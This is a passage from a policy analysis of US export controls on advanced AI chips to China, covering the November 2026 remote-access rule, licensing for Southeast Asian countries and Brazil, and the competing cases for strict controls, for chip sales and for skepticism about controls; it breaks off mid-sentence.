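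**Linked data centers.** BIS counts data centers together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so that an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several linked buildings. Two linked sites that each rent 500 H100s to a Chinese customer need a license because together they provide about 15.8 million TPP, although each provides only 7.9 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

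Under the provision, a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it could run finished models for millions of users. If Chinese companies respond like this, the rule will restrict training much more than inference.

The license requirement depends on what the exporter knows, but the regulations define knowledge broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The new rule also requires exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership from Group D:5 or Macau. A seller who asks no questions can be held liable, but one who asks sensible questions and receives convincing false answers probably can't, so the section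 will work less well against a carefully built shell company than against a careless supplier.

**Changes of use.** The license requirement continues to apply after delivery. Suppose a Thai data center buys 3,000 H100s for local banks, loses the contract and offers the chips to a Chinese AI company. US law treats this as a transfer within Thailand, and the data center has to obtain the license itself, even if it had no part in the original export.

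Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show a user, do not require a license. BIS says they do not pose the same national security threat. The exemption matters a great deal to Chinese internet companies, whose businesses depend on these systems. It is also hard to police, because the chips that rank videos can later be used to train a language model. An operator who relies on the exemption therefore has to know what the customer is running.

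**The 90-day deadline.** Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS has little direct control over chips already exported; its main leverage is over future shipments. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) mistakes the 90 days for a delay of the whole rule, which has been in force since November 19, 2026. Some shipments in transit that day have until December 21 to arrive.

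### Licenses for five more countries

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are excluded from the country requirement if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier market, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep importing chips while their local competitors wait for licenses. The exclusion covers only the country requirement, so an American cloud company in Singapore still needs a license under section 744.24 to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese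 customer.

The table shows how the two requirements combine. It leaves out the Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, and covers only cases where the exporter knows the facts.

| Who receives or uses the H100s | License before November 19, 2026? | License now? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, as buyer | Yes | Yes |
| A Malaysian company that serves only local customers | No | Yes |
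| An American company in Malaysia that serves only local customers | No | No, but the exporter reports |
| An American company in Malaysia that rents 2,000 to a Chinese AI developer | No, though BIS may disagree | Yes |
| A Japanese company in Osaka that rents 2,000 to a Chinese AI developer | No, though BIS may disagree | Yes |
| A Japanese company in Osaka that rents 500 to a Chinese AI developer, with no linked sites | No, though BIS may disagree | No |

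BIS has threatened governments as well as companies. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or lower status in the export control system. The rule also tightens the foundry checks described earlier.

### Whether the earlier rentals were legal

Several of the table's answers are qualified because the rule reopened a question that most companies had thought settled. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm concludes that US controls did not previously bar data centers from serving customers in countries where the chips could not be sent. In their reporting, Stanciuc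 and Garekar also treated the rentals as legal.

The new rule is less clear about this. BIS calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls" and says that exporters already needed a license to ship advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

Much may depend on the word "for". If it covers only chips that Chinese companies bought, a Malaysian data center was free to buy H100s and rent them out. If it also covers chips bought on a Chinese company's behalf, an operator might not have been free to order a cluster to one Chinese customer's specifications with that customer's money.

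The narrow reading seems stronger for ordinary rentals. BIS kept its cloud opinion in place for years while the rental business grew openly. When it dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned that a license might be necessary if an exporter knew that a cloud company would train models for Chinese customers that were intended for weapons or military-intelligence uses. It would have been odd to limit the warning to those uses if all large rentals to Chinese companies already needed a license. The 90-day period also supports the narrow reading, since agencies don't usually let people continue a violation for three months. The narrow reading doesn't protect a company that lied about who owned the chips or where they were.

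### How companies and governments reacted

Investors reacted before the rule took effect. Shares in the Malaysian data center contractor MN Holdings fell by as much as 19 percent during trading on November 17, according to *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026). *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, puts the AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule at $12.58 billion. That total includes projects that are waiting for a license and may still go ahead. The firm also expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them on chips abroad, which would fit the threshold's different treatment of training and inference. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published in the firm's newsletter, describes suppliers and lenders pulling back from anything connected with China.

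Malaysia is the most visibly exposed country. It attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects counting on Chinese demand are now at risk. The government did not publicly contest the rule. It said that data centers must comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

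Within hours, two Singapore ministries said they were studying the details, talking to affected companies and discussing with US officials how Singapore companies could keep "trusted access" to chips. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, quotes a government spokesperson who said that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws. The spokesperson condemned evasion without endorsing the American rule. The press has paid much less attention to Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

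The announcement came the same week as President Trump's planned visit to China. According to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026), US officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, and the administration was divided over how to regulate chip sales. There was a recent precedent for such a response. In October 2025, ten days after BIS published the Affiliates Rule, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments then suspended both measures.

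### Data centers inside the United States

Section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, but not sales within the United States, such as one from Nvidia to a data center in Virginia. A Chinese company can therefore rent chips in the United States that it could not rent in Malaysia without a license. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department allowed this under both President Biden and President Trump. One argument for allowing it is that American authorities can inspect a data center in Virginia and order it to cut off a customer. But model weights can leave the country as easily as they can leave a data center abroad.

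The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate rented computing power directly by adding remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act covers. BIS could then require a license when a foreign person of concern uses a controlled chip over a network, wherever the chip is. This would give BIS firmer legal ground than a rule that has to treat a new rental contract as a transfer of hardware.

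The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate had not passed it by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among pending legislation. The bill is not one of the three chip measures in the annual defense bill. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

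## The case for strict controls

The bills before Congress reflect the view that China should get as few advanced AI chips as possible, whether it buys or rents them. Several Washington analysts have argued for this in detail. *China's AI Chip Deficit* by Chris McGuire, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025, makes the fullest factual case. McGuire worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden and at the State Department early in President Trump's second term, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Two witnesses from think tanks made similar arguments to Congress in 2026: David Feith of the Hudson Institute, in *AI and the American Dream*, and Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*.

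The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Frontier AI will be a major source of military and economic power. Feith told senators that AI would drive growth, innovation and military affairs. He described Israel's strikes on individual Iranian commanders in 2025, and governments that could track particular people by their voices, locations and purchases. Those uses don't obviously require the best model in the world. His stronger example is Mythos, an Anthropic model whose abilities in cybersecurity came from work at the frontier.

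2. Frontier AI depends on computing power. McGuire calculates that the computing power needed for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. He considers chips the only part of AI in which the United States is still ahead. An essay from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis adds that a company needs far more chips to serve a model to the whole world than to build it.

3. China cannot make enough good chips. Even on generous assumptions, McGuire expects Huawei to produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

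4. The United States and its allies can withhold both the chips and the machines that make them. Feith thinks the tools may matter most, since a chip gives China computing power today while a tool lets it make chips for years. His clearest success is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which Dutch and American officials have worked together to keep from China since 2019.

5. Withholding the chips therefore preserves a lead worth having. McGuire estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split them equally and each put its share in one place, each would have a data center nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

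McGuire wrote before BIS published the conditions for H200 sales. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* puts the initial allowance at up to 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, less than a third of his figure. Even that many, according to the paper, would dramatically improve China's capabilities. China had received none by April 2026, according to Feith. McGuire's scenario is therefore a fair warning about unrestricted sales, but it overstates what the January rule initially allowed.

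The fourth premise depends heavily on other governments. Alperovitch reports that China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking tools in 2025, up from $10.7 billion in 2016, while the American share of those imports fell from 23 percent to 9 percent. American companies also ship tools from factories abroad, so that share probably understates their role. Supporters of strict controls therefore back the MATCH Act, one of the three measures attached to the defense bill. Under the act, the United States would press Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar restrictions and, if they refused, would use its jurisdiction over tools that contain American technology.

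### What Chinese executives say about shortages

Advocates often quote the companies that the controls are meant to constrain.

- **By January 2025:** DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that "our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." Alperovitch took the quotation from a RAND commentary published that month.
- **January 2026:** Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs within three to five years. The headline of Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026) comes from his description of Chinese companies' resources.
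- **April 2026:** Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, said that AI agents use far more tokens per task than earlier products. His company had cut sales of its coding plan to 20 percent of their earlier level in January, and on April 13 it gave users refunds, as Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported.
- **November 18, 2026:** Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said of the new remote-access rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Tencent's next model would take longer to train, according to Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*.
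- **November 19, 2026:** Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said the rule would "affect next year's products and services". He suggested that growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30 and 45 percent, from 53 percent in the latest quarter for AI and cloud together.

These speakers have interests of their own. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports one analyst's suspicion that the January remarks were meant to persuade Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia chips. If so, the gloomiest forecasts deserve less weight, but companies don't usually lobby for expensive chips they have no use for. The November remarks are harder to dismiss, because executives on an earnings call would normally rather reassure investors than announce a delay.

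The same calls also contain evidence against the case for strict controls. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that inference needed a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports his explanation that those chips had become much more efficient at inference over the past year. Wu said that Alibaba's own chips could already train very large models, but Alibaba has a reason to praise them because it plans to list its chip division on the stock market. The Asia Society essay, written months earlier, predicted that the shortage would hurt inference most. Zhipu's rationing fits that prediction, but Tencent now describes training as the bottleneck.

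### "China is building its own chips anyway"

Supporters of strict controls say that Beijing decided long ago to build its own advanced chip industry, so they reject the criticism that controls push China to do so. The Asia Society essay dates China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to 2014, eight years before the first general chip rule, and says that China has since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Feith lists industries that China came to dominate or supply for itself without comparable American controls, including solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and drones. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* argues that China already wants to catch up and that American sales would give it the means to do so.

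This history is good evidence that the controls didn't create Beijing's ambition, but it doesn't show that they had no effect on Chinese companies. Ganglani reports that Lau now expects every Chinese company to end up on domestic chips and says the controls will "speed up" the industry. The Asia Society essay accepts that the controls forced companies onto inferior hardware and calls this the friction they were meant to cause. Both sides can therefore agree that Huawei gained customers, but they disagree about whether that gain will matter more than the years of AI development that China loses in the meantime.

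Feith's list also poses a problem for him because it consists of Chinese successes, so he has to explain why chips should be different. He answers that controls deny China time, tools, know-how and scale, whereas nobody denied it the machines for making solar panels. The reply to the self-sufficiency argument therefore depends on how well the controls on chipmaking tools work.

If the shortage is so severe, China's refusal to import some American chips also needs explaining. McGuire considers the refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, and his only alternative explanation is that Beijing underestimates its own shortage. Feith, discussing the H200, says some officials may want to make Chinese AI companies rely on Huawei. That seems at least as plausible as bargaining. A government that has subsidized its chip industry for a decade might well accept slower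 AI progress for a few years to guarantee customers for that industry.

### Why leaks don't change their minds

Supporters of strict controls acknowledge that many chips get through. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Critics see a figure like that as proof that the policy has failed, but Feith sees the effort Chinese buyers put into smuggling as a sign "of a policy that is biting".

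His inference is only partly right. Smuggling shows that buyers want more chips than they can get legally, but every smuggled chip also eases the shortage. If supporters count both scarcity and smuggling as signs of success, it is hard to see what evidence they would count as failure.

The better argument for strict controls is that most leaks have identifiable causes that the government has barely tried to fix. Feith describes a gap that apparently opened in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had folded older restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into that rule, so once enforcement stopped, the subsidiaries could apparently buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in places like Malaysia until BIS issued a clarification on May 31, 2026. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, concluded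 from the episode that the rules should be clearer and stronger (FDD, 2026).

Enforcement might also reduce smuggling. The Asia Society essay says that smugglers can get around the current system of paper declarations by relabeling shipments in a rented warehouse. The Chip Security Act, which is also attached to the defense bill, would require chipmakers to add a way to detect where their chips are. If officials could confirm that chips sold to Abu Dhabi had stayed there, the essay argues, they could safely relax the rules for other countries. Alperovitch supports location detection as an aid to investigators but says it cannot stop diversion on its own. He also wants more civil penalties, which require less proof than criminal convictions.

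The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy supports stronger enforcement outside China but considers the verification requirements for H200 sales to China unenforceable. These positions are consistent because American investigators can at least ask for cooperation in Singapore, while they can't expect it in Shanghai.

How much leakage the policy can tolerate depends on what China needs. McGuire treats a country's total production of computing power as the best measure of its strength. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues instead that the controls should be judged by whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the best American ones. China could probably already match the largest American clusters at the time, which had about 100,000 chips. CSIS expects the controls to matter more by 2030, when it thinks training a frontier model will take millions of chips and combining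 smuggled and domestic ones will no longer be enough. In its view, the controls are meant to raise the minimum cost of competing rather than to stop every chip.

### A lasting lead or more time

Supporters of strict controls disagree about when the controls should end. Alperovitch wants a lead that China may never close. He expects AI systems to speed up their own improvement, which would give the first country to reach that point a growing advantage. He therefore opposes any license to sell advanced AI chips to China and compares such sales to "selling rockets to the Soviets" during the space race.

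The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a measurable target for a lasting lead, under which the government would hold China's total computing power to 10 percent of the American level. BIS would adjust its performance limits as Chinese chips improved. Some sales would continue, partly to keep China dependent on American hardware.

Others want the controls to gain time, but for different purposes. The Asia Society essay argues for keeping them until American chips, software and AI services are established in markets around the world. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, argued in April 2025 that denying China computing power would let the United States set standards for AI. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an argument more directly about safety in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that delaying authoritarian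 governments by a few years would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully.

The United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for concessions. A Just Security commentary on President Trump's chip policy supports using access to chips as leverage while insisting on an American lead for generations. Those aims are hard to combine, because access provides leverage only if the government is willing to grant it in return for something. Someone who wants time for a safety agreement could accept China getting the chips once it had agreed to verifiable limits, but Alperovitch could not, because he wants to keep the chips from China.

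### What the lead is for

The strongest objection in principle to strict controls applies even if they work. If the controls put American AI a year ahead but American companies spend that year racing one another, the United States will reach the same dangers no better prepared, and China will reach them a year later. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, found that policy in January 2026 sent mixed signals about what the United States was trying to accomplish. CSIS, which favors the controls, warns that a policy without defined measures of success is liable to drift.

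Supporters of strict controls usually answer that a lead over China is useful in itself. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expects the country that deploys the most computing power worldwide to gain leverage over the rules for using it. Feith wants the government to deny chips to China while helping American companies sell chips, cloud services and models everywhere else. If Alperovitch is right about self-improving AI, being first matters more than any plan for what to do afterward.

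These answers work reasonably well for people who want influence or market share. They are much weaker for those who want time to make AI safer, since the time helps only if somebody uses it for that. Feith recommends six bills and Alperovitch a long list of measures, but neither proposes safety requirements for American AI developers. The best remaining reply is that a government can write a plan for using the time later but may not be able to recover a lead it has given away. That would justify keeping the controls for a while without a plan, but not indefinitely.

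### The facts the case depends on

Whatever the lead is for, the strict case needs four things to be true:

- The controls keep a large amount of computing power from Chinese developers, even after counting smuggled and rented chips.
- China cannot make up the difference with its own chips, and Japan and the Netherlands will help keep it that way.
- Having less computing power makes Chinese AI weaker, later or less widely available.
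- The United States would lose more by strengthening Chinese AI than it would gain from the sales.

All of these conditions must hold for many years if the goal is a lasting lead, but only until the safety measures or the agreement is in place if the goal is to gain time.

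## The case for selling more chips to China

Most supporters of chip sales also want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they think that closing the Chinese market makes this harder. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund, sets out the reasoning in two articles. Nvidia argues along similar lines, and so did the Trump administration when it opened H200 sales. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

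1. China will obtain or build AI chips whatever the United States does.
2. Sales to China help pay for American research.
3. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's software stay tied to it.
4. A closed market gives Huawei guaranteed customers.
5. The United States therefore gains more by selling China chips somewhat behind its best than by selling none.

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* uses Huawei as its main evidence of China's progress. TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in 2019. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it had the slightly better 910B. ITIF also lists the Chinese government's chip investment funds: 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The last is as large as the first two combined, which fits ITIF's claim that the controls spurred China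 on, although the funds were already growing before the first general chip rule. Improvements in Huawei's chips also don't show that the company can make enough of them.

The claim about research is based on the high fixed costs of chip design, which a company can spread over more sales in a larger market. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* puts the American share of world semiconductor demand at 19 percent in 2024, while American companies had about half of global sales. Those figures cover all chips, and the home market is much bigger for AI chips. According to the same paper, the five largest American builders of AI infrastructure have committed $660 billion to $690 billion for 2026. Nvidia therefore depends less on China than the general figures suggest.

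ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* argues that American competition denies Chinese chipmakers the local scale they need to compete abroad. But if Alibaba buys an Nvidia H200 instead of a Huawei chip, the lost order hurts Huawei only if it leaves a chip unsold. McGuire's production estimate suggests that factory capacity limits Huawei more than demand does. If so, Huawei will sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and American sales will start to hurt it only when its production catches up with demand.

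### What software lock-in means in practice

Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made routines designed for them. Most AI developers use CUDA through a framework such as PyTorch and rarely write CUDA code themselves. When their program multiplies two matrices, PyTorch calls a CUDA routine that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for the chip. Huawei's equivalent is CANN.

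A Chinese company that moves a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's can keep much of its ordinary PyTorch code. But its engineers have to replace any operation that Huawei's software lacks, rewrite the routines they had tuned by hand, and divide the model differently among the chips, because Huawei's have different memory and links. They also have to check that training gives comparable results, because small differences in rounding can build up. When a run fails, they have to work out whether their code or Huawei's software is at fault. And other researchers keep releasing new code that works on CUDA first.

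The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, compares the competition over chips with the one between mobile phone standards. The European standard, GSM, beat a technically better American one, CDMA, because more companies relied on it. Advocates of sales don't want to leave China to Huawei partly because, if wide adoption can beat quality, a protected market of China's size could make an inferior chip the standard.

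Lock-in is probably weakest among the largest customers. A company that spends billions on chips can afford a team to move its software, and Google already trains its leading models on chips it designed. Universities and small firms find it harder to switch, but they buy few chips. AI coding tools should also make switching cheaper for everyone.

Chinese companies also have political reasons to prepare for a switch. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* describes Beijing's strategy as a portfolio, in which China uses foreign chips while subsidizing its own. Beijing knows that Washington could cut off supply at any time, so a period of open sales doesn't change that plan. The sudden halt to H20 sales in April 2025 must have reinforced that concern. ITIF criticizes such reversals on behalf of American companies, but they also undermine its own argument,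 because a prudent Chinese buyer won't depend on a supplier whose government changes its policy every few months.

Even if lock-in holds for chips, it may not extend to the AI models that run on them. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) criticizes the White House for expecting hardware sales to secure software loyalty, an idea it traces to the contest over 5G networks. The America First Policy Institute inadvertently gives an example when it reports that Africa's largest smartphone company built models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones, so that over 40 percent of the continent's smartphone users now get Chinese AI by default. DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips, but that did not win those phone users for an American developer.

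Lock-in may therefore slow the switch to Chinese chips, but it probably won't prevent it. ITIF largely accepts this, calling permanent Chinese dependence unrealistic. It wants to delay Chinese chipmaking, while advocates of strict controls want to delay Chinese AI.

### Banning military buyers or making China wait

Supporters of sales favor three different policies. The most permissive would keep few controls beyond those on military users. Nvidia has come close to this position in public. A Townhall column quotes its line, "No one should have an atomic bomb. Everyone should have AI." ITIF's earlier article also supports keeping chips from the Chinese military, but argues that losing the whole Chinese market would be worse than the problem the controls are meant to solve. It argues that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish," and so proposes restricting chipmaking tools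 instead.

This policy needs a reliable way to identify military users. ITIF would bar sales to every organization on the Entity List or the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, and would have the Commerce Department write another list if those two lists left gaps. But an unlisted cloud company could still buy the chips and rent them to the army. Military-civil fusion makes that a serious weakness, and American investigators have little chance of discovering the arrangement.

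A second option is to sell China chips that are a set distance behind the American frontier. ITIF's later article proposes that American companies wait six or twelve months before taking Chinese orders for a new chip, in addition to the ban on listed buyers. Companies could plan around a fixed date and would not have to design special chips for China. The administration has justified its sales in similar terms. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), the administration was planning to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier defended the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

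A limit of this kind loosens automatically. Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell chips in volume around the start of 2025, so by December 2026 the B200 would have met even a requirement to wait 18 months after release, although BIS still applies a presumption of denial to license applications for it. A "fourth-best" limit has the same problem, since it refers to a stronger chip each time Nvidia releases a new one.

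### A chip behind the frontier may still beat Huawei's

The strongest objection of principle is that a chip's lag behind the best American chips is the wrong thing to measure. American chips have improved so quickly that one a generation old may still be far better than anything a Chinese company can make. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called the H200 "six times better than the best chip available to China right now" and said China did not plan to match it for two years.

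AI Frontiers reports a much smaller lead for the H200, 32 percent over Huawei's 910C in processing power and 50 percent in memory bandwidth. The "six times" figure probably compares the H200 with the H20, which was the best American chip China could legally buy, since the H200 has about 6.7 times the H20's TPP. A Chinese company choosing between Nvidia and Huawei would care more about the 32 percent lead, and about how many 910Cs it could get.

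Advocates of sales cite the same gap to support their case. In *Overbroad AI Export Controls Risk Forfeiting the AI Race*, an opinion piece in The Fulcrum, the attorney Frank Francone repeats the sixfold figure and argues that Chinese firms offered such a chip would lose interest in inferior domestic ones. He is probably right about many of the buyers. But a chip good enough to draw buyers away from Huawei would also strengthen Chinese AI companies such as Alibaba, and the better the chip, the larger both effects.

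Advocates can't solve this problem by arguing that Chinese chips are already just as good, a claim that Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* attributes to them. If that were true, American sales would add little to Chinese AI, but Chinese companies would also have little reason to choose Nvidia. ITIF comes close to making this claim when it cites analysts who expected Huawei's next chips to match the H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. It also calls the H20 comparable to the H100, although the H20 is far slower at arithmetic.

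A more convincing reply is that Chinese AI would benefit but the United States would still be ahead. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive proposed that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He also wants the world's AI infrastructure to run on American technology. The weakness is that "more" could mean only 11 chips for every 10 in China, which anyone who values the present lead of roughly 10 to 1 would consider a disaster.

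### Matching Huawei's chips and capping the total

An April 2026 article in AI Frontiers responds to the objection with a third policy. It assumes the administration wants to sell chips to China and proposes two limits on those sales. American companies could sell only chips no better than the best ones China makes in commercial quantities. The government would also cap the number of chips sold, so that total American computing power stayed at perhaps eight or nine times China's.

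If the United States has 10 units of computing power and China has 1, a target of 8 to 1 would cap China at 1.25 units, so American companies could sell it a quarter as much as it already has. At 9 to 1, they could sell it about 11 percent as much. The allowance would rise as the United States built more data centers and fall as Huawei made more chips. This is awkward for anyone who wants to compete with Huawei, because American companies would have to sell less as Huawei became a more serious rival.

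The limit on quality would exclude the H200 for now, since it beats the 910C on both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. The H20 is harder to place because it is far slower than the 910C at arithmetic but has more memory bandwidth, about 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with the roughly 3,200 that AI Frontiers' comparison implies for the 910C. BIS would have to decide which measure counts, as it did before with the H20.

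The larger difficulty is that nobody knows China's total output. The Trump administration put Huawei's 2025 production alone at 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. AI Frontiers acknowledges the problem and suggests that officials choose which mistake they would rather make, setting a cautious ratio if they fear helping China too much. That is sensible, but the ratio would then partly reflect ignorance, and companies would lobby over the estimate as well as the policy. Even so, a ratio deals with the objection much better than a waiting period does, because it compares what China would buy with what it could make.

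### The American AI Exports Program

The same belief in spreading American technology is behind the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025 to sell that technology elsewhere. Groups of companies, called consortia, put together packages that a foreign buyer can take as a whole, from chips and data systems to models, cybersecurity and applications. American officials then present the approved packages abroad, under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. Approval may also bring access to federal financing and faster review of export licenses, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), which reported 78 applications by the June 30 deadline.

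In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM and several others named in *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The same month, the department agreed with Qatar to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026).

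The program has little money of its own and relies on bodies such as the Export-Import Bank. The bank had about $100 billion available to lend in September 2025, but its chair planned to use it for minerals, nuclear energy and gas. The America First Policy Institute doubts that faster licenses and diplomatic help are enough to attract large companies, and it wants the government to reserve about $75 billion from the bank and a development finance agency. The November 2026 rule may have made faster licenses more valuable, at least for companies that have no American parent and need permission to bring chips into Malaysia or Brazil.

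People can support the program without supporting chip sales to China. The institute wants strict security conditions so that exports don't benefit Chinese companies, and Feith favors selling to the rest of the world while denying chips to China. The program relies on the third premise of the case for sales, that users become attached to a technology, but applies it in countries whose governments aren't trying to replace American suppliers.

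### Who stands to gain

Nvidia would profit directly from sales to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been the industry's loudest advocate for them, Occhino (2026) writes in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*. She also reports that Nvidia gave $25 million to President Trump's White House ballroom project, and that Trump took credit for persuading Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang in November. At a December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The government also has a financial interest because it collects a tariff on the chips it lets through.

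These interests matter most where an advocate is also the source of a fact. ITIF quotes Huang as saying that China is "right behind us". Huang had a reason to say this, because controls look pointless if China has nearly caught up. The other side has commercial interests too. A pro-sales column in The Washington Times accuses American AI companies of lobbying against chip sales because they fear Chinese competition, and Anthropic, for one, has publicly supported the controls.

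### What would have to be true

The case for sales depends on China being able to get or make enough computing power that American chips would add fairly little. It also depends on Chinese companies still wanting those chips and Beijing letting them buy. House records released in November list licenses for more than 879,000 chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

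The sales must also lead Nvidia and AMD to do research they could not otherwise afford, and keep Chinese developers on CUDA after domestic chips become good enough for their work. Huawei must be short of customers, now or soon, and not just short of factories. Finally, the harm to Huawei and the benefit to American companies must outweigh whatever Chinese developers and the Chinese military could do with the extra computing power. The policy of matching Huawei's chips depends less on that last judgment than the other policies do, but it requires a reliable estimate of China's computing power.

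## The case that chip controls cannot hold China back for long

Some critics doubt that the controls can work, regardless of what chip sales would earn Nvidia. A person can hold this view and still oppose selling H200s to China. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told a House subcommittee that the controls had "utterly been futile", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025). Most skeptics are more moderate. They accept that Chinese companies are short of chips now but expect better software to make up for the shortage, or enforcement to fall behind the rules. Others think having the best model matters less than U.S. policymakers assume.

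### Better software, fewer chips

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the controls rest on the outdated assumption that whoever has the best chips advances fastest in AI. Developers can also improve models with more efficient algorithms. The paper's main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors.

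Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, made an early version of this argument. They examined Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on Nvidia's H20, which it could then buy legally. Tencent had published its training code, so the researchers could see how it coped with a weak chip:

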